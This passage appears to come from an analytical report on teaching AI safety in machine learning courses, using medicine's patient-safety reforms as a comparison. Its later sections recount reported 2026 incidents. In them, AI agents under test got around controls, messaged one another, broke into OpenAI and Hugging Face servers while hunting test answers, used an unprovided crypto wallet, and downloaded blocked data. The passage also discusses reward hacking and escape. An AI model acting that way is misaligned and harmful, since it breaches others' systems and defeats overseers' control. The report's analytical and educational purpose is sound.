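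Anesthesiology also had several advantages that medicine as a whole did not have in 1999.

| Condition | Anesthesiology in the 1980s | Medicine as a whole in 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| One specialty | A single society could set standards for most of the doctors involved | Dozens of specialties, each with its own society |
| Clear technical remedy | Two devices detected common causes of death and brain damage | Errors of many kinds, with no device to catch most of them |
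| Direct financial incentive | Safer practice cut the doctor's own premium | Savings were spread among hospitals, insurers and patients, and medical schools got none |
| Early research on causes | Incident interviews from 1978, then claims files | Large record reviews that counted injuries but explained few of them |

Leadership may belong on this list, though it is easy to credit a leader after a reform succeeds. Pierce was well placed to act when he took office, and he used the position to start the safety committee, the claims project and the standards committee. Leape wrote in 2001 that no group of physicians understood the systems view of error better than anesthesiologists, while most other doctors still did not accept it.

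Other specialties can reproduce some of these conditions. Harvard's insurer later offered lower premiums to obstetricians, and then to surgeons, who took a course in teamwork. But trials of team training leave it uncertain how much a short course helps patients, whereas a capnograph could alert an anesthesiologist to a misplaced tube on the first breath. Anesthesiology also still had safety problems of its own. In 2000 Gaba was still hearing reliable reports, some from reputable hospitals, of anesthetized patients on ventilators with no anesthetist in the room.

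## Syllabus studies of safety in core machine learning courses

Anesthesiology residents learned routine monitoring on the job rather than in a separate course. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a machine learning course in which students check each model for dangerous failures as part of building it. In machine learning, a computer adjusts a mathematical model to fit examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Many people who build AI systems first study the subject in a core course, meaning a standard introductory course or one their degree requires.

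No published study appears to have measured how many core machine learning courses teach safety. Researchers have mostly counted courses that mention ethics, so their results allow only a rough comparison with safety teaching in medicine in the years after 1999.

### Safety, ethics and the core course

In *Beyond Prompting*, Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026) define AI safety education as teaching students to recognize common failures of AI systems, plan simple tests for them and propose remedies. They distinguish it from AI ethics, which deals with values, norms and effects on society. The subjects overlap, since a test of whether a hiring program rejects qualified women belongs to both. A class can also cover one without the other, as when a lecture on privacy law leaves out how to test a system, or when students practice tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards without discussing values.

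Where safety is taught within a degree also matters. An elective on AI safety can cover the subject in depth, but only for students who choose it. An ethics module takes up a session or two of another course and often deals with privacy or bias. Safety content in the core machine learning course would reach everyone who takes it, including students with no prior interest in safety. A university can therefore offer a good safety elective and several ethics modules while most of its machine learning students never learn to test a model for dangerous behavior.

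### What researchers have counted

Saltz and colleagues (2019) reviewed 186 courses in AI, machine learning and data science at 20 leading American computer science programs. Garrett, Beard and Fiesler, in *More Than "If Time Allows"* (2020), report that 36 of these courses mentioned an ethical topic in the syllabus or course description. Some of the 36 were ethics courses. Only 12 percent of the technical courses mentioned an ethical topic, even though the reviewers tended to include doubtful cases.

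Garrett and her co-authors then examined 20 technical courses that did mention ethics. Most covered it only in the last two classes, and one listed it as a topic for discussion "if time allows." Bias, fairness and privacy were by far the most common subjects. They also examined 31 separate AI ethics courses, 87 percent of which covered bias. The researchers' eight main categories did not include safety. AI's possible threat to human existence came up under philosophy, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under the future of AI.

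*How AI Ethics is Taught* (Aljedaani and Parthasarathy, 2026), the largest recent American count, covers 955 publicly available syllabi for AI-related courses at leading universities. AI ethics appeared in 83 of them, or 8.7 percent. Most of the 83 were technical courses that gave it one or two sessions. The usual themes were algorithmic bias, data privacy, transparency and social impact.

This does not show that ethics teaching has declined since 2019. The 8.7 percent includes courses devoted to ethics, so the closest earlier figure is 36 of 186, or 19 percent. But the earlier review covered only 20 programs and accepted any mention of an ethical topic. The newer review may have used stricter criteria, and it could include only syllabi available online.

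Parthasarathy also worked on a similar study in India, the only one of these counts with a separate figure for safety. For *AI Ethics Education in India*, Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi (2025) looked for syllabi from the country's 100 top-ranked engineering institutions and obtained 3,395. Only 75 of them, or 2.2 percent, had substantive content on AI ethics. That share is lower than the American one partly because the sample included computing courses of all kinds. Of the 75 courses, about 60 percent spent one session on the subject, 20 percent spent two, and 7 percent were devoted to it entirely.

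Safety and robustness, which covered reliability, resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, and secure behavior in real use, appeared in 12 of the 75 courses (16 percent). That is about one in every 280 syllabi. The 12 cannot be taken as a count of core courses, because the 75 included electives such as Trustworthy Machine Learning, and Mittal and colleagues did not report which courses the 12 were. None of the 75 syllabi described an assessment specifically on AI ethics, so a student could probably have skipped the session without losing marks.

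*'Do I Have to Take This Class?'* reviews the ethics requirements of 250 computer science degrees worldwide. Almost half of the universities offered no course in computing ethics, and 33 percent required one. The review left out ethics taught inside technical courses, as *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) points out, so it would not have counted ethics teaching in a machine learning course, however good.

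Specialized AI degrees do only slightly better. Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S*, analyzed 66 AI majors and 87 AI minors as they stood in April 2026. Seventy-seven percent of the majors required a machine learning course, but only 37.9 percent of the majors and 24.1 percent of the minors required an AI ethics course. The study's list of course types includes responsible or ethical AI but not safety.

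| Sample | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI, machine learning and data science courses at 20 US programs, 2019 | Any mention of an ethical topic | 12% |
| 955 AI-related courses at leading US universities, 2026 | AI ethics content | 8.7% |
| 3,395 computing courses in India, 2025 | AI ethics content | 2.2% |
| The same Indian courses | AI safety and robustness | About 0.4% |
| 250 computer science degrees worldwide | A required computing ethics course | 33% |
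| 66 US majors in AI, 2026 | A required AI ethics course | 37.9% |

The first four rows give shares of courses and the last two give shares of degrees, so the higher percentages at the bottom do not mean more teaching. A degree may include dozens of courses, and it counts if only one of them is on ethics.

### What students do in existing courses

In 2024, Tan and colleagues taught a graduate elective at a private science and engineering university in Japan. It met for three and a half hours a week over seven weeks. The 35 students began with standard machine learning topics, such as why a model that fits its examples too closely does badly on new ones. They then studied generative models, which produce text or images, and alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend.

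Students did no programming. For the midterm, each team chose a failure, such as a chatbot confidently stating something false, and outlined the risk, a way to test for it and one or two remedies. The final project was a longer plan with a report and a presentation. Teams had to identify who might be harmed, choose tests, define what would count as passing, and justify their remedies. This work is more demanding than a lecture on principles would be, but students did not run the tests they planned.

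In an anonymous survey at the end, 11 of the 19 students who replied said they had sufficiently learned to reason about ethics and safety, and two said they had not learned it at all. The other 16 students did not reply, and nobody tested what the students had learned.

Some safety electives involve more technical work. In a sample of courses that Tan and colleagues reviewed, Stanford students complete assignments and a final project, and students in a student-led Berkeley course do two or three small projects. A Carnegie Mellon course covers data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from, and jailbreaking, or getting around a model's safeguards. University of Tübingen's *AI Safety* (2026) describes a master's course with weekly lectures and exercises on large language models and AI agents. MIT students can also join an eight-week reading group outside the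 course catalog. It assigns no work between meetings, according to MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026).

Ethics modules can reach students who would never choose a course on ethics. A Harvard program places short ethics sessions in existing computer science courses. *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) reports that 14 courses took part in its first three semesters, including Introduction to AI, where students discussed machines and moral decisions. The subject is worthwhile, but a student could discuss it well without learning how to tell whether a particular system is safe.

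A required course is another way to reach every student. According to *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), one master's program in AI requires all its students to take a technical course on fairness, accountability, confidentiality and transparency. The course teaches these topics through reproducibility, or checking whether published results hold up. Its teachers explain in *Reproducibility as a Mechanism for Teaching Fairness, Accountability, Confidentiality, and Transparency* (2021) that they made it a separate course because they were adding it to an existing program. Adding a course is simpler than persuading colleagues to rewrite theirs, but it leaves the core machine learning course unchanged.

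*Teaching Probabilistic Machine Learning in the Liberal Arts* (2025) comes closer to changing the machine learning course itself. It describes a course that ties mathematical choices, such as what to assume about the distribution of the data, to their effects on people. The students' questionnaire included a question about whether the ethics had helped them understand the mathematics. The same design could work for safety, since an assumption that fails on unfamiliar data can make a model dangerous as well as unfair.

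### Guidelines, accreditation and textbooks

About once a decade, professional societies publish guidelines on what an undergraduate computer science degree should contain. The current guidelines, *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (2023), known as CS2023, are from ACM and IEEE-CS, which represent computing in general, and AAAI, which represents AI researchers. CS2023 recommends 270 classroom hours of material for every computer science student. Sixteen of those hours are on AI, including four shared with other subjects. The 2013 version had no AI in the equivalent category.

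Machine learning gets four of those hours, and applications and societal impact get three. The chapter *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists the topics. Under machine learning, every student should learn how to evaluate a model on data it has not seen, where its shortcomings lie, and how bias and unintended consequences arise. The societal impact topics include ethics, fairness, trust, privacy, human oversight and sustainability. Neither "safety" nor "alignment" appears among the required AI topics. A teacher could easily cover safety under evaluation or oversight, much as residency directors could have covered patient safety under systems-based practice, but the wording does not require it.

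The shortage of hours is partly deliberate. Eaton and Epstein explain in *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum* (2024) that the drafters kept the required material to a minimum so that small colleges could teach all of it. According to ACM's *AI Gamma Revision Report* (2023), a reviewer wanted more emphasis on ethics, and the drafters then raised the time for societal impact from two hours to three. The chapter also advises teachers to combine ethics with the methods it applies to rather than leave it for a separate class.

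Amruth Kumar, who helped lead the project, told IT Brew in *Why Prof Amruth Kumar wants to make ethics unavoidable in computer science* (2024) that computer science graduates must engage with ethical questions if they want to be professionals, but the guidelines cannot force them to. Muzny and colleagues found no documented case of a university applying the guidelines to its whole curriculum. CS2023 is voluntary, like the AAMC's competencies, but the AAMC's list has patient safety as one of its main headings.

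ABET, the main American accreditor of computing degrees, has more power over the programs that seek its approval. Its *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2025) requires graduates to be able to make judgments based on legal and ethical principles. Programs must also cover security, privacy and the effects of computing on society. But the criteria for computer science degrees do not mention AI or machine learning, so they do not require programs to teach AI safety.

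ABET has also proposed criteria for degrees with AI or machine learning in their names. The seven fundamental topics include "Ethics and responsible AI" but not safety. According to CSAB (2026), the lead society for these criteria, ABET's computing commission approved them in July 2026. A final vote was due on 6 November, and the criteria would then apply from fall 2027. CSAB also describes a proposal to add the responsible use of AI to the requirements for all accredited computing programs, which ABET will not decide on until fall 2027. "Responsible use" could mean anything from safety testing to rules about students using chatbots for homework. Departments can also manage without ABET accreditation much more easily than American medical schools can without LCME accreditation.

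Nobody seems to have searched the leading machine learning textbooks for safety chapters, as Kane and colleagues searched medical ones. Mittal and colleagues come closest. They found that more than 90 percent of the 75 Indian courses that included AI ethics listed no reading specifically on the subject and relied on standard texts such as *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* and *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*. Reading lists alone do not show what those books contain or which chapters the teachers assigned.

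### What a syllabus can establish

A syllabus is fairly good evidence that a teacher planned to cover the topics it lists. It is weaker evidence that the teacher actually covered them, especially any scheduled last, and weaker still that unlisted topics never came up. A teacher may spend a whole class on models that fail when conditions change and list it as "generalization." A search for "safety" would miss that class, and a search for "ethics" might count a lecture on copyright.

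Public syllabi are also an uneven sample. Garrett and colleagues warned that one of their sources probably overrepresented teachers who were active on social media and willing to share materials. In India, fewer than half of the 100 institutions posted detailed course information on their websites. Teachers who publish their syllabi may be more likely to teach ethics, in which case the true shares are even lower. Course counts give a seminar for 12 students the same weight as an introduction for 600.

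Automated searches will make larger samples possible, but their results need checking. *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (2025) used a language model to count features of the syllabi in its sample, but the model counted more syllabi than the sample contained. The researchers verified the model's counts by hand.

In the samples available, most AI courses do not list ethics, and those that do usually give it one or two sessions. Safety is even less common than ethics in the one study that counted it separately. The share of core machine learning courses that teach safety is unknown.

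### A survey of machine learning instructors

The 2006 and 2012 surveys of clerkship directors offer a good model, because they put the same basic question to one informed person at each school. For machine learning, that person would be whoever last taught the main introductory course. Researchers could draw departments at random from the 569 institutions that Muzny and colleagues examined, which produce 86 percent of American computer science graduates. The questionnaire would need a short definition of safety, with examples, and questions such as these:

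- Does the course have explicit teaching on safety, and for how many minutes?
- Which topics from a fixed list does it cover, and which of them appear in graded work?
- Is the course required, and how many students took it last year?
- Should students learn about safety in this course, in another one or not at all?
- What prevents more teaching: time, expertise, materials or the lack of a departmental requirement?

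Asking about minutes and grades would let researchers report both a loose figure and a strict one, and avoid conflicting results like those of the medical surveys. They should also collect syllabi and assignments from some respondents to check their answers. If 160 instructors replied and 10 percent taught safety, the margin of error from sampling would be about five percentage points.

Getting replies would be the hardest part, unless a professional association sent out the survey, as one did for the clerkship directors. When the AI Index (2021) asked 73 universities about their teaching of AI ethics, only 18 replied. If half of those 18 had reported a particular kind of course, the true share among the 73 could have been anywhere from 12 to 88 percent. The form also had no option for ethics modules inside other courses, so universities had to write them in under "Others." A survey of safety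 teaching could easily miss safety modules in the same way if it asked only about separate courses.

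## Reports and incidents that might play the same part for AI

A survey could show how many instructors teach safety, but not what would persuade the others to start. In medicine, people usually credit a single report with starting the change, and several recent documents and incidents have raised hopes of something similar for AI. The history of *To Err Is Human* suggests six features to compare them on:

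- A number the public grasps: the figure of 98,000 deaths a year reached more people than the argument behind it.
- Identifiable victims: newspaper readers already knew of Betsy Lehman, Willie King and Ben Kolb.
- A cause that does not accuse the profession: the committee blamed faulty systems, so medical organizations could support it without calling their members careless.
- A known remedy: aviation and anesthesiology offered methods to copy.
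- A trusted author: the Institute of Medicine belonged to the academy that advises the federal government.
- A body able to act: President Clinton could give orders to federal agencies, and Congress could pay for research.

One successful report is a weak basis for this list of features, especially since luck also helped it succeed. The Institute's 2001 report on quality gives the list some support, because it came from the same committee but had no death toll and drew far less attention. The features also explain the public attention to the 1999 report better than its effect on teaching. The last feature was missing for medical schools, since none of the committee's nine recommendations addressed them or their accreditor.

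### Three documents

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement was short enough for people with very different views to sign, but it left no room for evidence or a remedy. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) cites a survey of how Americans saw the statement. Nobody appears to have studied whether the statement affected university courses.

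The best match for the Institute of Medicine's authority is a series of reports that governments commissioned at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The latest edition is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed and had full control of its content. Repeated editions make it possible to track a problem over time, which nobody did for the 1999 death toll.

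The 2026 International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026*. Governments that disagree about AI policy can all support a neutral review of the evidence. That neutrality gives the report its authority, but it is probably also why the report doesn't call for action. Its intended readers were officials. According to the launch announcement, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the findings were expected to inform a summit in India later that month.

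On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier." Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 of them, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. A few days later, Willison (2026) gave the number as 1,324 and named Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the signers. OpenAI supported the letter in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but expected the need for pacing to arise only "at some point in the future."

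The letter makes a specific request to a government that could grant it. The problem it addresses can also be explained without blaming the people who build AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a game where all might gain by slowing down together but none wants to slow down alone. The signers know the technology well, but they work for the companies whose conduct is in question. The same was partly true in 1999, when 14 of the 19 members of the *To Err Is Human* committee were physicians.

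### Incidents in 2026

The best-documented incident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. The models were working as agents, carrying out tasks on their own with tools such as a command line. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had relaxed its usual safeguards but meant to keep the agents off the internet. The agents got around the controls and left messages for one another. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to look for answers to the test.

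Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew where the attack had come from, and OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July. The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also broken into real systems during testing.

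In September, the Australian government revealed that in June an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance program, and accessed both public and non-public files. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized the company's response. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) uses emails and texts to describe delays and worries within the government.

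OpenAI also keeps a public list of cases in which its agents misbehaved. It disclosed at least six in September, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026), and the total had reached 19 by mid-October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an agent that paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet its testers had not given it. Another downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked its request. Both agents raised the question of permission or ethics in their written reasoning and then went ahead.

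### The candidates compared

| Candidate | Number | Victims | Cause | Remedy | Author | Body able to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *To Err Is Human* | 44,000 to 98,000 deaths a year | Named patients | Faulty systems | Methods from other industries | Institute of Medicine | Congress, federal agencies, hospitals |
| Extinction statement | None | None | None given | None given | Researchers and company heads | None named |
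| International AI Safety Report | No single headline figure | No central case | Varies with the risk | No policy recommendations | Over 100 independent experts | Governments, if they choose |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Signatures only | None | Competition | Tools still to build | AI company employees | US government |
| Hugging Face incident | 41 servers | At least two companies | Disputed | Isolation, monitoring, changes to training | OpenAI and outside investigators | OpenAI, regulators |
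| Medicare breach | None | A government agency | Disputed | Much the same | Australian government | Australian government |
| OpenAI's published cases | 19 cases | Mostly organizations | Partly rewarded cheating | Much the same | OpenAI | OpenAI |

In general, the documents do better on authorship, and the incidents do better on victims and causes. None has a number comparable to 98,000 deaths. None is addressed to universities either, which was also the 1999 report's main weakness as an influence on teaching.

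### The Hugging Face incident as the strongest candidate

The Hugging Face incident fits Birkland's strict definition of a focusing event better than the 1999 report does. It was sudden and unusual, it harmed identifiable companies, and most officials heard of it at about the same time as the public. An OpenAI team had seen earlier signs in late May, when agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant those signs were.

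It also affected people with the power to act. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios. The company later called it a "warning shot." On 3 August, state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about reports of red flags before the intrusion, according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?* Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organizations to develop open security tools, though Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes it as mostly a lobbying effort.

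The incident's greatest weakness as a parallel is that it did people little harm. The intruders took credentials and some private data, but nobody died or even lost electricity for a day. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay by advocates of halting the most advanced AI development, compares two earlier cyberattacks. The 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, caused panic buying and lines at gas stations without doing any physical damage. Attacks on Ukraine's power grid were technically more sophisticated, but made little lasting impression outside the security community. If people remember disruption to ordinary life, they may soon forget a break-in at a company most of them had never heard of.

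OpenAI's account of the causes is the most valuable part for a teacher. The company identified four patterns: reward hacking, persistence at seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend. OpenAI illustrates it with an old boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle, collecting targets, and never finished the race. A core machine learning course could cover reward hacking in one class, because every student has to choose what to measure and reward.

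The details would suit such a class well. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed in agents' messages during the incident. Most of the agents already had the right answer. They kept going because they had read online that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

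Students could analyze the incident, like the Lehman overdose, in two ways. Many headlines said the agents "went rogue," which treats the model as the culprit. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a German media lab, objected that this wording lets the companies avoid saying they "messed up" their experiment. A systems analysis would examine the relaxed safeguards, the unsolvable tasks and the signs that no one acted on in May.

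Systems analysis moved blame away from doctors in medicine, but in AI it moves blame toward developers, who may welcome it less because their decisions make up much of the system. In an essay quoted by Forlini, Bengio argues that automated scoring programs probably rewarded cheating they failed to detect during training, which made such cheating more likely. Developers might accept this explanation more easily because the fault lies in a common method rather than in one engineer's carelessness. Similar disclosures by Anthropic and Meta suggest that the problem was not confined to one company, though they do not establish that the cause was the same.

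OpenAI investigated its own failure, much as Dana-Farber did after Lehman's death. The security company CrowdStrike advised it, and two AI safety research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent report on the models' behavior. Skeptical readers therefore don't have to rely on OpenAI's account alone.

### Signs of change in universities

No study or news report found so far shows that any of these candidates changed a core machine learning course. It is too early to expect such evidence for the 2026 incidents, because most instructors had probably planned their fall courses by the time OpenAI explained what had happened. Courses in the spring of 2027 will be a fairer test. More than three years have passed since the 2023 statement, but nobody has compared syllabi from before and after it.

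The closest evidence comes from security education. Geller (2026), in *As frontier models go rogue, colleges beef up AI cybersecurity education*, reports that AI security programs are appearing across the United States, from undergraduate classes to professional certificates, and that student interest in AI safety is surging. Geller writes that the recent hacking incidents "further underscored" the need for such teaching, which suggests that they strengthened a trend already started by employers' demand for workers. The programs also reach students who choose security, rather than nearly everyone who studies machine learning, as the core course does.

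Other new courses have no obvious connection to the incidents. Barak's *CS 2881R* (2025) describes a graduate course on AI safety that Harvard was already offering in fall 2025, which requires students to know the basics of machine learning. *Two New Artificial Intelligence Courses to Launch Fall 2026*, from University of Toronto Mississauga, describes an applied AI course for computer science students that discusses safety, privacy and sustainability throughout. The university doesn't cite any incident as the reason for the course, which it designed to complement its existing AI and machine learning courses rather than change them.

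Teachers can also use collections of incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) cites a classroom study of the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures, as a way to make students aware of harm. Anesthesiologists used closed insurance claims in much the same way.

### Published arguments about warning shots

In AI policy, a "warning shot" is an event that falls short of catastrophe but alarms people into preventing one. Most people who write about warning shots want governments to restrict AI, and hardly any discuss teaching.

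*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that we should expect warning shots. Developers now retrain and replace their models frequently, so a model that expects to be changed soon might act before it can succeed, and reveal the danger through a clumsy attempt. Early writers on AI safety had often assumed that the first clear evidence of danger would come too late to be useful. The Hugging Face incident fits the paper's argument only partly. The agents did act early and left plenty of evidence, but they were after test answers, not control.

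Four days after OpenAI's disclosure, Leong (2026) wrote in *What should the EA community be doing now* that the incident had "blown the Overton Window right open," meaning that people would now take seriously policies they had previously dismissed. One reader replied that it was the first AI development their mother had heard of. Another had found Reddit users who dismissed the story as marketing. These accounts are anecdotes. Tangermann (2026) reports in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image* that skepticism about AI passed a symbolic threshold for the first time in an August poll by the Pew Research Center. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Neither poll shows how much the incident contributed to these views.

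On the opposing side, *Warning shots for AI existential risk* sets out eight conditions for a successful warning shot. The event has to be likely, early enough for people to respond, visceral, sudden and unexpected. People must attribute it to AI, it must turn them against further development, and a suitable policy must be ready. A pandemic that someone started with AI's help would be terrible enough, but investigators might never trace its origin, and governments might respond by investing in AI for medicine. The essay concludes that quite plausibly no warning shot will bring an adequate response.

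*Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for a halt, uses COVID-19 as its main example. Before the pandemic, experts had worried about laboratories that make viruses more dangerous. Afterwards, many researchers thought a laboratory leak was at least possible, but such research was still largely unrestricted around the world in 2025. The page also predicted in August 2025 that when AI systems tried a little harder to escape, "it won't be news." That prediction was wrong. Less than a year later, an escape from a test environment made national headlines and stopped a leading company's training. Events have not yet refuted the page's doubt that governments would respond adequately.

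*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* sets an even higher bar by requiring that more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development, a standard that few events in the history of any technology would meet.

A professor can spend an hour teaching reward hacking without being hostile to AI or believing that it threatens human survival. The Hugging Face incident may therefore lead professors to change a lecture even if it fails as a warning to governments. But governments could also respond when professors don't, since the White House responded to *To Err Is Human* within weeks, while medical schools took years.

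### The case for needing a shock

For years, some AI security experts thought that only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would create enough public pressure to make policymakers act, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). They were talking about regulation, so applying their view to courses is an inference. The medical history gives it some support, since the New York findings drew little notice until the 1999 report used them. Officials also often dismissed warnings about AI incidents as hypothetical or alarmist.

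A real event also helps in the classroom, as it did with medical students who had not yet worked with patients. Machine learning students are in a similar position, because few have released a model that could hurt anyone. A real event may also be the only outside reason for a department without a strong accreditor to treat safety as urgent.

The medical evidence cannot show that the shock was necessary, because nobody counted safety courses before 1999. Three Mile Island influenced medicine more through the research on human error that followed it than through fear.

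### Changing practice without one

Anesthesiologists adopted monitoring standards 13 years before *To Err Is Human*, which suggests that a field can improve without a national report. No published work seems to make this argument about machine learning courses, so what follows is an inference.

Core machine learning courses already teach students to test a model on data it has not seen, and it did not take a disaster to add this to the syllabus. Students learn it because a model that fails the test does not work, and because instructors grade them on it. If developers came to regard a test for reward hacking as part of building any working agent, instructors could add it the same way, through assignments. They would not have to drop a lecture to make room for it, just as residents did not need extra classes to learn routine monitoring.

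Employers could speed this up. OpenAI has promised stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's life, more isolated test environments and much more monitoring of agents' reasoning. It will need people who can do this work, and departments like to teach skills that get their graduates hired. Insurers could also help, as they did in Massachusetts, by charging less to companies that run agreed tests, though no source describes such a discount for AI.

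AI lacks two of anesthesiology's advantages. It has no simple device equivalent to the capnograph, and Forlini notes that misalignment has no known complete solution. OpenAI's remedies are also designed for a large company and are of little use to a student training a small model on a laptop.

The other is a long record of research on causes. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that AI companies cannot trace a failure as NASA traced the Apollo 1 fire to its probable sources, because AI is "grown and not crafted." OpenAI's investigation partly answers this by connecting the agents' behavior with particular tasks, rewards and gaps in monitoring. But the company could say only that rewarded cheating during training "may have contributed" to what the model did later. Anesthesiology also had the *20/20* broadcast, so it is not a pure example of reform without a public shock.

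### Years between the shock and the syllabus

Medicine had a death toll, a president's attention and an accreditor with power over every MD program, yet fewer than half of the clerkship directors surveyed in 2012 reported an explicit patient safety curriculum. That record gives little reason to expect the Hugging Face incident to transform machine learning courses in a year or two, unless those courses can change much faster than medical ones did.

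The title of the forum post *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* sums up the general objection to expecting an event to come to the rescue. One commenter suggested hoping and preparing instead for "windows of opportunity", when the public and policymakers happen to be paying attention. The 1999 report fits this advice, since it reached a government with a task force and an agency ready to use it.

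For teaching, preparation would mean having materials ready, like the slides that most clerkship directors said in 2000 they would use. An equivalent for machine learning might be one class on the Hugging Face incident, with a short coding exercise in which students train an agent on a badly chosen reward, see how it exploits the flaw, and then fix the reward. An instructor with no background in safety could probably teach this. Nobody has asked instructors whether they would use it.

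### Learning the wrong lesson

A report or an event can also draw attention to the wrong thing. Some Americans, for example, read the 1999 report as a call to punish doctors and nurses. Several critics see a similar danger with reports and incidents involving AI.

Lawfare applies the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype," criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps advertise its products. The article suggests that OpenAI used the crisis to its advantage, not that it staged the breach. It makes the same complaint about open letters on extinction signed by people who run the companies building the technology. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, thinks journalists panicked because they accepted the industry's story. In his view, the agents were simply not properly restricted, and "cheating" and "hacking" are the wrong words.

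Higgins is right that the restrictions failed, and OpenAI admits this. But the agents did run code on another company's servers without permission, and they described this as arguably unauthorized in some of their written reasoning, so "hacking" seems a fair word. The criticism is more useful as advice to teachers, because a class will learn more from asking why the scoring program rewarded the agents than from marveling at how capable they were.

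The new security programs could be an early example of a partial lesson. Universities are right to teach students to protect AI systems, and weak security did let the agents out. But a student could learn to defend a network well without considering how a company's choice of rewards led its own model to become an intruder.

Another risk is that OpenAI's 19 cases, the closest thing AI has to a count, could easily be presented as a trend. Most happened in May or June but were discovered months later, so the count partly reflects how hard the company searched. Nobody has published the number of tasks the agents completed without trouble, so a rate can't be calculated. Hospitals have the same problem with voluntary error reports.

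A more reliable figure would require something like a record review, in which independent reviewers could read a random sample of agents' logs and judge whether each one contained a serious unauthorized act. The logs would be better evidence than hospital charts in one respect, because they often include the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. Reviewers would still disagree about what counts as serious, as the New York physicians did about negligence, and they would need the companies' permission to see the logs.

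Press attention distorts the picture further. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) urges policymakers to develop automated tools that flag incidents with more coverage than their severity warrants. Such tools would also help instructors who choose their examples from the news.

Even so, a flawed focus is not necessarily worse than none. Hospitals and researchers took safety more seriously even though the report's death toll was disputed. An essay cited in *Views on AI aren't binary* argues that attention to extinction has probably not distracted people from AI's present harms, as many feared it would after the 2023 statement.

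### Where the comparison with medicine is weakest

The 1999 committee counted deaths that had already happened. The extinction statement could not have included a similar figure because, like much of the concern about AI, it is about harm that has not happened yet. One reply is that AI now has incidents of its own, and that safety training does not depend on deaths, since doctors also learn from near misses. This reply works well for failures such as reward hacking, which students can reproduce on a small scale, but less well for the larger claims. A break-in at Hugging Face shows that agents can escape a badly secured test. An instructor can teach that incident without settling whether a much more capable system would threaten humanity, since reasonable people who agree on what the incident shows can still disagree about the larger threat.

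Another difference is that computer science departments have no accreditor as powerful as the LCME. Most medical schools had begun to teach some patient safety before the LCME explicitly required it, so schools can evidently start without being forced to. But they may start with only one lecture, and without an accreditor, nothing prevents the next instructor from dropping it. Employers might provide some of the missing pressure. More than 1,200 people at the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier," which asked for help from Washington, not universities. Departments would probably listen if those companies said what they wanted new graduates to know about safety.

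Machine learning courses may also be quicker to revise than medical curricula. A medical school has to negotiate over hours in a shared four-year timetable, while one professor can often replace a machine learning lecture over a weekend. Instructors must update their material anyway because the subject changes so fast. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) reports that enrollment in computer science is declining even as students in other fields want to learn some of it, which also gives departments a reason to try new things.

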